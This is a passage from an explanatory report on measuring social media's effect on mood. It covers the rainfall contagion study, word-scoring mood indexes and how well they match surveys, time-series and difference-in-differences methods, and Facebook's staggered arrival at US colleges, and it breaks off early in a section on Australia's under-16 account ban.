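The data covered all English-speaking Facebook users in the 100 most populous US cities for 1,180 days, from January 2009 to March 2012. According to UC San Diego's *Facebook Feelings Are Contagious, Study Shows* (2014), they included more than a billion status updates by over 100 million people. Rain falls on whole cities, so the effective sample is far smaller, at most 118,000 city-days (100 cities × 1,180 days). Like the 2012 experiment, the study scored posts with LIWC, so its results cover only the emotion people expressed in posts.

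A rainy day raised the number of negative posts by 1.16%, or about one extra for every 86, and lowered the number of positive posts by 1.19%. These effects are small, but rainfall can still serve as an instrument as long as its effects are clearly real, and the confidence intervals for both were well away from zero.

| One extra post by a user | Change in friends' posts | Estimate | 95% interval |
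|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | +1.75 | 1.51 to 1.99 |
| Negative | Negative | +1.29 | 1.19 to 1.38 |
| Positive | Negative | −1.80 | −2.33 to −1.27 |
| Negative | Positive | −1.26 | −1.70 to −0.81 |

The paper bases its headline claim on these estimates: for each person whom the rain affects directly, one to two others change what they express. That wording is a little misleading, because the 1.29 extra posts are a total across all of a person's friends. If the person has 100 friends, each would write about a hundredth of a post more. Averaging the two same-emotion estimates gives roughly 1.5 indirect posts for each direct one, so the total effect of rain is about two and a half times the direct effect.

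Coviello and colleagues estimated that a rainy day in New York produces 1,500 extra negative posts there and about 700 among friends elsewhere. The second number is less than half the first because it leaves out friends within New York. The method can't measure contagion inside a city, where the same rain falls on everybody. The figure of one to two others therefore assumes that local friends respond as distant ones do. Fowler suggested in the university's announcement that local friends probably influence each other more, so the true spread could be larger.

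The estimates may also be too large. A γ of 1.29 means that if rain falls on all of Phoenix residents' friends in other cities and raises those friends' negative posts by 0.20 points, negative posts in dry Phoenix rise by about 0.26 points, which is more than the rise among the people who were rained on. And if each extra negative post produces 1.29 more among friends, those should produce 1.66 among their own friends, then 2.15, with each round larger than the last. Negative posts did not keep multiplying this way after each storm. Perhaps the estimate already includes several rounds, because Phoenix residents also read each other's posts, and negativity from outside could spread among them the same day. In that case, one post's influence on direct friends is smaller than 1.29. Or rain elsewhere might affect posts in Phoenix by some other route. Either way, the study is stronger evidence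 that expression spreads than it is for the size of the effect.

The Facebook result is also hard to reconcile with the Framingham study, where friends living more than a mile apart had no detectable effect on each other. The two findings could both be true if Facebook spreads moods between people who would otherwise rarely be in touch, or if moods spread within a day and fade long before Framingham's next medical examination.

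### Other routes from the rain to a dry city

*Instrumental Variables* (2014), an economist's review, calls the exclusion restriction the method's most critical and usually most controversial assumption. Researchers can seldom prove that it holds, so the best they can do is think of ways it might fail and test those.

The obvious problem is that friends often get the same rain, because storms cover whole regions. Coviello and colleagues therefore kept only the days when a city was dry. When they repeated the analysis on rainy days, the estimates were about as large. Using only dry days removes the effect of a city's own rain, but a dry city near a wet one may still be cloudy and cold.

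Friends' posts might also match because both are about the weather. If someone in Seattle complains about the rain and a friend in Phoenix replies that the heat is awful too, both posts score as negative, but only the topic has spread. Coviello and colleagues controlled for how often people posted about the weather, and the estimates hardly changed. The university's announcement describes this as removing weather posts, which would be a different test. Such a control would miss posts about things that rain causes. For example, a storm in Chicago can delay flights across the country and infuriate a traveller stuck in Denver who has read no posts from Chicago.

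Rain changes a lot besides mood. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 ways weather instruments might violate the exclusion restriction. Mellon argues that if rain affects all the things researchers have used it to study, it can hardly affect any outcome through just one of them. Direct effects of a plausible size would overturn many of the published results. Coviello and colleagues are less exposed than most, because their outcome is in a different city from the rain. But rain also keeps people indoors, where they may phone or message a distant friend. A gloomy phone call is still emotional contagion, but it doesn't happen through the News Feed. So even if the estimates are right, they describe influence between Facebook friends by any channel, and a regulator couldn't attribute all of it to Facebook.

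*Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) showed in simulations that when both rain and the outcome follow regional trends, standard tests can find a nonexistent effect in up to 99% of cases. Mood and rainfall both vary with the seasons, and these patterns differ between the Pacific coast and the Gulf. Coviello and colleagues tested whether future weather, and the posts that went with it, appeared to affect friends' posts today. Future rain can't affect today's mood, but it belongs to the same season and region, so a seasonal coincidence should have shown up in this test too. None of the four models found a significant effect. This is the most reassuring of their checks, though a non-significant result doesn't prove that the effect is zero.

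Other researchers can't easily rerun the analysis with better controls, because Facebook holds the posts. Two of the authors worked for Facebook at the time, and the company's stated policy was to work with researchers who wanted to replicate published findings.

### What spillover does to an experiment on users

Most experiments on feeds assume no spillover between users, which statisticians call "no interference". VanderWeele and An (2013) note that this assumption generally fails where social interaction can influence how an exposure produces its effect, and most activity on a social network is social interaction.

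Let *D* be the direct effect of a new ranking on a user's mood, and *S* the extra effect of having all of one's friends on it too. If a random share *p* of users get the new ranking, then, ignoring further rounds of influence:

*users with the new ranking change by D + pS*

*users with the old ranking change by pS*

*measured difference = D*

*effect of giving it to everyone = D + S*

The experiment measures *D* correctly, but a regulator needs *D + S*. In the earlier invented example, *D* was a drop of 0.06 points, and affect fell by 0.04 among friends on the old ranking. If half of all users had the new ranking, *S* is 0.08, and launching the ranking for everybody would lower affect by 0.14, more than twice what the experiment showed. A larger experiment would only estimate the 0.06 more precisely.

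The rainfall study suggests that *S* could be about one and a half times *D*. At that ratio, the shift of 0.02 SD in users' words in Facebook's 2012 experiment would have become 0.05 SD if the company had altered every feed. This is a rough guide at best, and not only because of the doubts about the estimate. Rain changes what people write but not how the feed ranks posts, whereas a new ranking also changes which friends' posts people see, so it could show gloomy posts to more people or to fewer. The ratio also comes from a time when feeds consisted mainly of friends' posts. A user's mood has fewer ways to reach people they know on a feed full of strangers' videos.

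A company could measure *S* directly by varying the share of users who get the new ranking. It might give the ranking to 20% of users in some cities and 80% in others, then ask the users still on the old ranking how they feel. If they feel worse in the 80% cities, the difference is spillover, since nobody changed their feeds. This comparison would miss spillover between cities, though, and in the New York estimate, about a third of the extra negative posts came from people who lived somewhere else. Similarly, staggered rollouts, such as Facebook's arrival at one US college after another, capture the spillover among students at the same college but miss what reaches their friends at colleges still waiting.

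## Mood indexes built from social media posts

A mood index can capture spillover that an experiment on individual users misses, because it includes posts from everyone affected. But an index that covers everyone has no comparison group, so researchers usually start by comparing it with its own earlier values.

A team at the University of Vermont built the best-known index, the Hedonometer, from Twitter posts. *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network* (Dodds, Harris and colleagues, 2011) used it to score 4.6 billion tweets that more than 63 million users posted over three years.

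### How the Hedonometer scores words

The Hedonometer gives each word a happiness score, whereas LIWC, the program used in Facebook's 2012 experiment, only records whether a word is on a list. Dodds and colleagues took the 5,000 most frequent words from each of four sources (Twitter, Google Books, song lyrics and the *New York Times*) and merged them into a list of 10,222 different words. They then collected 50 ratings of each word from people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who rated how the word made them feel from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy). "Laughter" averaged 8.50, "food" 7.44, "reunion" 6.96, "truck" 5.48, "the" 4.98, "of" 4.94 and "funeral" 2.10.

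The score of a text is the average score of its words, with each word counted as often as it occurs:

*happiness of a text = sum of (word's score × times it occurs) ÷ total occurrences of scored words*

Here are two invented samples of ten words each:

- A: "the laughter of the reunion, the food of the truck"
- B: "the laughter of the funeral, the food of the funeral"

| | All ten words | Without neutral words |
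|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 58.18 ÷ 10 = 5.82 | 22.90 ÷ 3 = 7.63 |
| Sample B | 49.94 ÷ 10 = 4.99 | 20.14 ÷ 4 = 5.04 |
| Gap | 0.82 | 2.60 |

The last column leaves out words that score between 4 and 6, as the Hedonometer does. "The" and "of" make up six of the ten words in each sample and pull both averages towards 5, so dropping them roughly triples the gap between the averages. The filter leaves only 3,686 words, which account for about 23% of the words in tweets. The choice of 4 and 6 is partly a matter of taste, but Dodds and colleagues found that the daily series looked much the same for a wide range of cut-offs.

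This method ignores word order, so it often misreads individual posts. *A Comparison of Lexicon-Based and ML-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2023) notes that such errors may not matter in a large amount of text if they are unconnected. But they are sometimes connected, as on 24 May 2010, when the index dropped while people were tweeting about the last episode of the television series *Lost*. The word "lost" scores 2.76. Dodds and colleagues call the drop an arguably false result, though other negative words also became more common that day.

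It takes surprisingly few words to do this. A word's contribution to a change in the index is:

*(word's score − previous average) × change in its share of scored words*

If the previous average was 6.0 and "lost" gained 1.5 percentage points, its contribution is (2.76 − 6.0) × 0.015, or about −0.05. That would take one extra "lost" in every 290 words on Twitter. A drop of 0.05 would be easy to see on *Average Happiness for Twitter*, a chart from the University of Vermont Complex Systems Center that covers well over a decade on a scale of only 5.6 to 6.4.

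The index also depends on what people are discussing. Christmas Day was the happiest day of each year from 2008 to 2010. In the three years that Dodds and colleagues studied, Michael Jackson's death caused the largest one-day drop, and the lowest day was 2 May 2011, when news broke that US forces had killed Osama bin Laden. Many people who tweeted about it were presumably pleased. The University of Vermont Complex Systems Center attributes the low score to a very negatively viewed character meeting a very negative end. This is a serious weakness for a regulator, because a ranking that showed people more war news would lower the index by changing what they discussed, regardless of its effect on their mood.

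### Daily and seasonal rhythms

Mood varies by the hour and the season, and any effect of an algorithm is added to that variation. In *Diurnal and Seasonal Mood Vary with Work, Sleep, and Daylength*, Golder and Macy (2011) measured these rhythms in 509 million tweets by 2.4 million people in 84 countries. They used LIWC and measured positive and negative words separately because the two were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.08).

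They also subtracted each person's own average from that person's scores. Otherwise, if people who stay up late are gloomier than early risers, the average tweet would get gloomier after midnight even if nobody's mood changed. The same precaution matters whenever the mix of people posting changes.

Positive words peaked early in the morning and again near midnight, while negative words were rarest in the morning and increased through the day. At weekends, the morning peak came almost two hours later, and positive scores averaged 0.058, compared with 0.054 on weekdays. In the United Arab Emirates, where the working week ran from Sunday to Thursday, the late peak and higher scores came on Friday and Saturday. This suggests that the work schedule matters, rather than the particular days of the week.

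The weekend difference is about four positive words per thousand. That is roughly four times the largest change in Facebook's experiment, which hid posts for a week and shifted emotional expression by about one word per thousand at most.

Golder and Macy's seasonal result is much smaller. People used more positive words when the days were getting longer, but the correlation was only 0.0012, which accounts for between one and two millionths of the variation. With 14.3 million monthly observations, even a correlation that small was statistically significant.

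### Checking the indexes against surveys

If mood indexes measure how people feel, they should agree with surveys. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) tests whether tweets show which places are happier. It compares over a billion tweets from 2009 to 2015 with 1.73 million answers to Gallup's well-being surveys in 1,208 US counties.

Counties that scored higher on the Hedonometer's word list reported lower satisfaction with life (r = −0.27), and so did counties that used more of LIWC's positive words (r = −0.21). Much of this error in direction came from a few common words. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive words that LIWC found, and people in poorer and less happy counties used them more. "Lol" can signal flirting, irony or sympathy as well as amusement. Words such as "frustrating" and "embarrassing",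 which LIWC counts as negative, were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better-educated people use them more. When Jaidka and colleagues removed three words from LIWC's list, its correlation with reported happiness rose from −0.13 to 0.13. Removing 15 words from the Hedonometer's list raised its correlation from −0.07 to 0.16.

Models that learned from the survey answers which words go with well-being did much better, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.64 for the best method. But some of the words they learned reflected wealth. They linked "mortgages" and "taxes" to satisfied counties because people who tweet about them tend to own homes and earn more. Such a model is useful for finding prosperous places but may be of little use for judging a new feed, which could upset people without changing their wealth.

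Studies that follow one population over time have had better results. *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (Garcia, Pellert and colleagues, 2021) compared 1.5 billion British tweets with a weekly survey by the polling company YouGov, which asks about 2,000 people which of twelve moods they felt in the past week. Men wrote 64% of the tweets whose author's gender was known, so Garcia and colleagues gave men and women equal weight. After examining data up to October 2020, they preregistered their analysis of the following months, predicting that the correlations between the tweets and the survey would hold.

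| Mood in the survey | How they scored tweets | Correlation to October 2020 | Correlation in the following months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | Word list | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Sad | Language model | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scared | Word list | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Scared | Language model | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Happy | Word list | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Happy | Language model | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Tweets tracked survey measures of sadness well but did not track fear well. For happiness, only the language model worked, which is a problem for the Hedonometer and other indexes that rely on cheerful words. Garcia and colleagues note that two weekly series of US election polls agreed with each other about as well as the tweets agreed with the surveys, with correlations of 0.66 for Joe Biden's support and 0.53 for Donald Trump's. This comparison favors the tweet measures because support for both candidates was fairly steady in 2020,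 and even accurate polls can correlate poorly when support changes little.

Sad tweets were 75% more likely than other tweets to refer to a third person. Twitter users may partly be reporting the moods of people around them, which would help explain why tweets from such an unrepresentative group track the mood of the whole country. If so, the index would also be less sensitive to a change that affects only Twitter users.

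The closest match between posts and surveyed mood comes from Austria. For *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (2021), Pellert, Metzler and colleagues worked with the newspaper *Der Standard*, which asked readers of its website about their mood for 20 days in November 2020 and received 268,128 answers. The share of positive answers had a correlation of 0.93 with the sentiment of 452,013 posts in the newspaper's forum. For Austrian tweets the correlation was 0.63, and it rose to 0.90 when the researchers compared each day's tweets with the previous day's survey, a comparison they hadn't planned in advance. In the forum posts, the frequency of negative words from LIWC's German word list had almost no correlation with surveyed mood (0.03), perhaps because Austrians complain in dialect that the list doesn't cover.

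### Right about weeks, wrong about places

A simple model shows how an index can follow a country from week to week and still rank its towns in the wrong order:

*index = local writing habits + b × mood + noise*

In an invented example, the index is the contribution of writing habits plus *b* times average mood, and *b* is 0.5. Average mood is 7 in a prosperous town and 6 in a poorer one. Writing habits contribute 2.6 in the first town and 3.2 in the second, where people write "lol" more often. The index is then 2.6 + 3.5 = 6.1 for the prosperous town and 3.2 + 3.0 = 6.2 for the poorer one, so the poorer town wrongly appears happier. If a pandemic lowers mood by 0.4 in both towns, both indexes fall by 0.2. Comparing a town with itself a week earlier removes the effect of writing habits, but comparing it with another town doesn't. Comparing the same town over several years may not remove the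 effect either, because slang changes and people join and leave the platform.

Correlation also doesn't measure the size of a change in mood. An index that moved half as much each day would have had the same correlation of 0.93 with the Austrian survey. To learn how much unhappier people were when the index dropped by 0.02, researchers would have to calibrate it against a survey and assume that *b* stayed the same.

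The validation studies took place largely during the COVID-19 pandemic, when mood changed a lot. If mood had varied only a fifth as much from day to day and the noise in the Austrian index had stayed the same, the expected correlation would have fallen from 0.93 to about 0.45. A new ranking algorithm would probably change mood less than a lockdown, so these studies are much better evidence that an index can detect a national crisis than that it can detect the effect of an algorithm.

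### A feed change in the same week as bad news

The standard way to look for an effect in a single series is an interrupted time series. The analyst fits a trend to the data from before a change, extends it as an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and checks how far the later data depart from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the usual equation:

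*Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX*

*Y* is the index, *T* is the time since the series began, and *X* is 0 before the change and 1 after it. β₂ is the sudden jump and β₃ is the change in slope. In the worked example, hospital admissions for acute heart problems fell by 11% after Italy banned smoking in public places in January 2005.

Suppose a platform's index for Canada has stayed at 6.00 for ten weeks. On a Tuesday, the company gives all Canadian users a new ranking, and the next day an earthquake abroad kills thousands of people. The index for the following week is 5.92. The equation gives a β₂ of −0.08, which counts the whole drop as an effect of the ranking, because in weekly data the earthquake coincides with the change in *X* from 0 to 1. More years of earlier data wouldn't separate the two effects.

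A comparison group would. Australian users saw the same news but kept the old ranking, and their index fell from 6.10 to 6.04. The estimate becomes:

*effect of the ranking = (5.92 − 6.00) − (6.04 − 6.10) = −0.02*

So the earthquake probably caused three-quarters of the drop, assuming Canadians would otherwise have reacted just as Australians did. If more Canadians had relatives near the earthquake and their index would have fallen by 0.08 anyway, the ranking had no effect. Researchers must also choose how to include the comparison group in the equation. Because this choice had received little attention, *Are We in Control?* (Manca, Mackay and Lewsey, 2026) used simulations to compare four methods.

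Several change dates would be more convincing than one. If the company launched the ranking in Canada in March, Australia in May and Ireland in July, and each country's index fell at its own launch, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. The company could also withdraw the ranking and see whether the index recovered. *Inferring Effects of Major Events through Discontinuity Forecasting of Population Anxiety* (2025) used dates that differed by place to measure how anxious the language in US counties became around each county's first death from COVID-19, then repeated the analysis with a randomised control event. Surveys couldn't have done this, since Gallup's panel collected about 4,600 answers a week across 2,617 counties, or fewer than two per county.

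Analysts can also rerun the analysis as if the change had happened at another time. *The health impact of Scotland's Baby Box Scheme*, a study of free supplies for newborns, moved the start date by up to 48 weeks in either direction to see whether the effect faded. If a mood index dropped by 0.02 on many invented launch dates, a drop of that size on the real date would be weak evidence that the launch affected mood.

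Researchers have applied much of this approach to real feed changes, but measured reactions to news rather than mood. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) compared reactions to 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organisations with reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as Walmart's and the NFL's. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news fell by 78% while reactions to the other pages rose. The news decline reversed when Meta stopped demoting political content in 2025. The size of the decline, the rise on the comparison pages and the reversal after the policy change are strong evidence that the algorithm changed what people saw.

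A mood index would be harder to interpret. Talaga and colleagues counted 399 policy announcements by Facebook and Meta from 2016 to 2025, about one every eight days, so almost any dip in mood would fall close to one. Each week's figure can also depend heavily on the previous week's. In the reactions data, this dependence was so strong (0.985 out of a maximum of 1) that the nine years of weekly averages contain about as much information on the long-run level as four independent weeks.

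### When the feed changes the index itself

Even with a good comparison group, the new ranking can change the index without changing anybody's mood. In the Canadian example, suppose people who post mainly about everyday life write 80% of the scored words, with an average score of 6.10. People who post mainly about politics write the other 20%, with an average of 5.60. The index is then 0.8 × 6.10 + 0.2 × 5.60 = 6.00.

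The new ranking brings political posts more replies, so the people who write them post more and now produce 24% of the words. The index becomes 0.76 × 6.10 + 0.24 × 5.60 = 5.98, a drop of 0.02. This is the whole estimated effect of the ranking, although nobody's mood or choice of words has changed. Subtracting the Australian change doesn't remove this drop, because only the Canadians got the new ranking.

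*The Free Caesareans Policy in Low-Income Settings*, an evaluation of health policy in Mali, lists three main threats to an interrupted time series: the population changes, the method of measurement changes, or something else happens at the same time. A hospital study can often rule out the first two by checking that clinics kept recording the same kinds of patients in the same way. A new feed ranking can cause both of these changes on the day it launches, because it affects who posts, which posts get attention and therefore what people write next, and how often users repost a message.

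There is some evidence that changes to feed ranking affect what gets posted. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examined three changes to the News Feed, including one in June 2016 that aimed to show people more from friends and family. Facebook pages responded by publishing more political posts, both in number and as a share of all their posts. A mood index built from those posts would probably have moved too.

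A fixed panel of users, each with equal weight, removes the effect in the Canadian example. Leaving out reposts also helps, and the Hedonometer's website offers separate series for original tweets and retweets. But panel members can still post less, as some people may have done in Facebook's experiment, or change their tone because indignant posts now get more replies.

Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, show that following the same users over time isn't enough to make a mood index match a survey. They followed 21,576 British Twitter users for 35 weeks. For each week, they trained a small add-on to a language model on that week's tweets, then gave the model YouGov's question about mood. The model's answers tracked the survey well for "scared", "sad" and "happy", but moved in the opposite direction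 to the survey for "optimistic". They also showed a surge of fear around 1 June 2020, when Britain was relaxing its lockdown, but the survey did not. A conventional classifier showed the same surge in the same tweets, so the model probably didn't cause it. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that more worried people may have been tweeting that week, or that people express fear differently online and in surveys.

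### Lost data and machine-written posts

Most of these studies relied on cheap access to Twitter. In 2023, the company closed its academic programme and priced its enterprise service at $42,000 a month, according to *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024). *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) reports that a million tweets a month, once free to researchers, now cost $5,000, and that the company threatened to sue researchers who kept their old datasets. The Hedonometer used about 50 million messages a day. Buying that many at $5,000 per million would cost roughly $7.5 million a month, though a bulk buyer would presumably pay less.

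The Hedonometer's Twitter chart does not go past 2023. Researchers still publish new indexes, but some of these also stop in 2023. *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (2025) scores 2.6 billion US tweets from an archive that ends on 12 July 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the archive covers less than eight months of its use.

Meta offers researchers a library of public posts. Since December 2025, researchers have had to apply directly to Meta for access, according to SOMAR (2026), a social media archive at the University of Michigan. Those who use the archive's secure computing service pay $1,000 to join and $371 a month in 2026.

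Posts since 2023 are also harder to interpret, because people didn't write all of them. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites estimates that AI generated about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024, and roughly 40% of contributions on Medium and Quora. The source of those figures, *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), found that such texts differ from human ones in language and topic. Even a machine share of 2.5% could hide the drop in the Canadian example. If human posts average 6.00 and machine-written posts average 6.80 (an invented figure), that share raises the index by 0.02.

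Filtering out machine-written posts isn't reliable. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used a detector that needs at least 200 characters, more than Twitter's original limit of 140. The detector also failed to identify machine-written comments reliably. Posts and comments from 2024–25 scored almost the same as those from 2021–22, which could mean that Reddit contains little machine-written text or that the detector misses it. People also ask chatbots to polish their own posts, which blurs the line between human and machine writing. If chatbots made everyone's posts sound more cheerful, a mood index would rise even if the chatbots were also making people lonelier.

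Language models have improved the scoring, as the British results for happiness show. But if a company updates the model halfway through a series, the update alone may shift the scores, a problem that a fixed word list avoids. Researchers can prevent this by scoring every post, old and new, with the same version of the model, provided they still have the old posts.

*Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) scored Reddit posts from January 2024 to July 2025 for signs of depression. Average risk was mostly stable but rose moderately in several communities in the first half of 2025. According to the paper, the data can't show why. Chatbots are one conceivable cause among many, but their use grew gradually and in many countries at once, so researchers have no clear launch date to test and few places without chatbots to use for comparison.

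## Facebook's arrival at US colleges and Australia's age limit

Unlike chatbots, Facebook at first had a separate launch date for each place, so some places had it while others were still waiting. It opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then at one college after another, until it let in the general public in September 2006. Students needed an email address from a college on the list, so those at other colleges couldn't sign up early. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used these dates to estimate how Facebook affected students' mental health.

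In December 2025, Australia did roughly the reverse. A new law required platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts, starting on the same day nationwide.

### Subtracting one change from another

Economists call the subtraction in the Canadian earthquake example difference-in-differences. Here it is again for two colleges, with invented figures for the share of students who report severe depression:

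| | Spring 2004 | Spring 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| College that got Facebook in autumn 2004 | 30% | 35% | +5 |
| College that got Facebook in autumn 2005 | 26% | 29% | +3 |
| Gap between the colleges | 4 | 6 | +2 |

Looking only at the first college would suggest that Facebook raised the share by 5 points, but the share also rose by 3 points where there was no Facebook. Comparing the two colleges only in 2005 would suggest 6 points, but 4 of those were there a year earlier. Subtracting one change from the other removes both problems:

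*effect = (35 − 30) − (29 − 26) = 2 percentage points*

This is correct only if the first college's share would also have risen by 3 points without Facebook. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can check it directly, because the first college did get Facebook.

With hundreds of colleges, the same idea becomes a regression:

*poor mental health = college + survey wave + β × Facebook available + student's characteristics + noise*

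The "college" and "survey wave" terms serve the same purpose as the "city" and "day" terms in the rainfall study, and *β* is the effect of Facebook's arrival. Makarin told Hendrix (2023), in *A Causal Link Between Facebook and Mental Health*, that any other cause would have had to reach the colleges in the same staggered order as Facebook, which makes coincidence unlikely.

### What happened to students' mental health

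Braghieri and colleagues collected Facebook's launch dates at 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which listed the newest colleges. They combined the dates with the American College Health Association's twice-yearly survey of students, using more than 430,000 responses from 17 waves between spring 2000 and spring 2008. The main estimate uses 359,827 of those responses.

The survey had no questions about Facebook, so a student counts as exposed if their college had access at the time. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile. The estimate therefore averages over users and non-users and includes effects that spread between friends, which an experiment on individual users would miss.

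The outcome is an index of poor mental health. It combines questions about symptoms, such as how often in the last school year the student had felt too depressed to function, with questions about diagnosis, therapy and antidepressants. Braghieri and colleagues put the answers on a common scale, averaged them and expressed the result in standard deviations. The index is closer to a measure of clinical distress than of everyday mood. Because many questions cover a whole school year, students who answered soon after Facebook arrived were partly describing the months before it.

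After Facebook's arrival, mental health at US colleges worsened by 0.085 SD (standard error 0.033). The 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.15, so the effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Braghieri and colleagues put their estimate at about 22% of the effect of losing a job.

Symptoms of depression and anxiety worsened most, while the estimates for anorexia and bulimia were close to zero. The share of students who reported severe depression at least once in the past year rose by about 3 percentage points. To translate the index into clinical terms, the team gave more than 500 other students both the survey's questions and standard screening questionnaires. They used the results to predict, from survey answers rather than diagnoses, that Facebook raised the share of students with depression by 2 points from 25%, and the share with generalised anxiety disorder by 2 points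 from 16%. Across all students, the increases in diagnoses, therapy and antidepressant use were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but all three rose among students whose age, sex and other fixed traits put them at the highest risk.

Students might also have become more willing to admit to depression. Braghieri and colleagues found no drop in the number of students who skipped the mental health questions and no rise in reports of other stigmatised experiences, such as illegal drug use. Both results count against this explanation, although neither rules it out.

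According to the paper, Facebook accounts for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. This figure is the 3-point effect divided by a 12-point rise. The calculation assumes that Facebook affected students in 2019 just as it did in 2005, and Makarin told Hendrix to treat the result with great caution.

### Comparing oneself with other students

Braghieri and colleagues think Facebook harmed students mainly by leading them to compare themselves unfavourably with their peers. People post about their parties and not their evenings alone, so anyone who takes the posts at face value will underestimate how well they compare. If everyone compared themselves accurately, about half of students would find that they were doing better than the typical student and might feel better for it.

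Two kinds of evidence fit this account. The effect was larger among students who had more reason to feel left out or worse off, especially those living off campus and those with credit card debt. After Facebook arrived, students also came to believe that their peers drank more, while their own reported drinking changed much less. Students living off campus, who saw less of campus life in person, changed their beliefs the most. Beliefs about drug use didn't change, which makes sense because profiles at the time often mentioned alcohol but very rarely showed drugs.

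The drinking results are good evidence that Facebook gave students a distorted picture of campus life, but they don't show that the distortion made anyone depressed. Students in debt or living off campus differ from others in many ways. Braghieri and colleagues accept that these students may have suffered more for some other reason, but they found no significant evidence for the main alternative they tested, which was that the internet had become more of a distraction from students' work.

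### Harvard and the community colleges

The fullest criticism is *thefacebook and mental health trends*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog by Dean Eckles, a researcher who has worked for Facebook and Twitter. Eckles calls the general approach promising but isn't convinced by the result, because Facebook didn't choose its colleges at random. It began with Harvard and other elite universities and reached community colleges towards the end. It expanded gradually, partly for fear of being overwhelmed by traffic as its rival Friendster had been, and, as Eckles understands it, gave priority to campuses where a competitor might appear.

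Students at the first colleges to get Facebook already had worse mental health than those at the last, and the gap was about as large as the effect that Braghieri and colleagues attribute to Facebook. Comparing how much each group changed removes any gap that stays constant, but when two groups start out so different, it's harder to believe that they would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. Students at elite colleges may also have taken up other internet services sooner.

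Leaving out either the first or the last group of colleges also makes the result statistically insignificant. To protect colleges' privacy, the health association hid the exact launch dates and gave only the semester. Colleges that got Facebook one semester apart therefore provide little clean data, while the first and last groups provide two full semesters in which one had Facebook and the other didn't. Without the first group, the elite colleges, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD with a standard error of 0.040, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.14. That interval includes both zero and the original estimate of 0.085, so leaving out the elite colleges makes the finding less certain but doesn't contradict it.

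Trends can diverge when every college's rate grows by the same proportion. Suppose 33% of students at elite colleges and 30% at community colleges report severe depression, and a national trend raises both rates by a tenth. The rates become 36.3% and 33%, so a difference-in-differences estimate of Facebook's effect would be 0.3 points too high. But to produce the whole estimated effect of 3 points this way, both rates would have to double within a couple of years, so proportional growth is a weak explanation by itself. It's more plausible that something happened only to elite students in 2004 and 2005.

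Braghieri and colleagues tested the assumption in several ways. They found no sign that the groups were already drifting apart in the semesters before Facebook arrived. Eckles replied to a reader that the intervals for those semesters are too wide to rule out a good deal of drift. Letting each group follow its own straight-line trend lowers the estimate only to 0.077, but this adjustment wouldn't remove a change that began abruptly in 2004. The results also held when they allowed colleges with different starting levels of mental health to change differently from one survey to the next.

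They also responded to a draft of the post. They argued that leaving out the first group could make the effect look too small, because those students were at higher risk and had had Facebook the longest. Eckles accepted this as a point about the size of the average effect. But he answered that if the first group was at higher risk, there is more reason to doubt that it would have moved in parallel with the rest.

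Staggered dates also create a technical problem, because the standard regression partly compares colleges that have just got Facebook with colleges that already had it. If Facebook makes students 2 points worse off every semester, a college in its first semester and Harvard in its third both worsen by 2 points, and comparing them shows no effect. Braghieri and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with four newer methods that avoid such comparisons, and found effects that grew over time. Eckles quotes the economist Scott Cunningham, who noticed that the older method's semester-by-semester estimates show no significant effect, so an economist with the same data a few years earlier might have reported finding nothing.

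The best answer to Eckles is a different comparison in the same paper. In early 2006, a first-year student at Harvard had had access to Facebook for one full semester and a final-year student for more than three. Comparing students within one college and one survey wave avoids comparing Harvard with a community college, and mental health was again worse after longer exposure. This design assumes that the gap between first-year and final-year students would have been the same across colleges without Facebook. Eckles notes that the design has its own weaknesses but doesn't examine them. The evidence as a whole makes it more likely than not that Facebook's arrival did some harm, but 0.085 SD is an unreliable estimate of how much.

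### A Facebook without a feed

Any harm Facebook did as it spread through the colleges didn't come from ranking, because at the time it had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of posts. Students also generally couldn't share photos. The study measures what happens when a whole campus gets a social network, but it doesn't measure the effect of ordering posts differently.

Braghieri and colleagues argue that the findings still matter because people still use social media to look at carefully chosen pictures of each other's lives, and phone feeds show them those pictures all day. This is reasonable but untested. A feed full of strangers' videos might prompt fewer comparisons with classmates, or it might lead users to compare themselves with richer, better-looking people instead. The paper's only numerical support is that severe depression worsened by 0.07 SD in the colleges, close to the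 0.09 SD change in depression in a 2018 experiment that paid individuals to leave Facebook for a month. The two studies differ so much in method and population that the match could be a coincidence.

### Taking accounts away from everyone under 16

Australia's law has applied since 10 December 2025. It requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts, and it sets no penalties for children or their parents. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considered ten platforms to be covered, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Children can still watch videos on some of these platforms without logging in.

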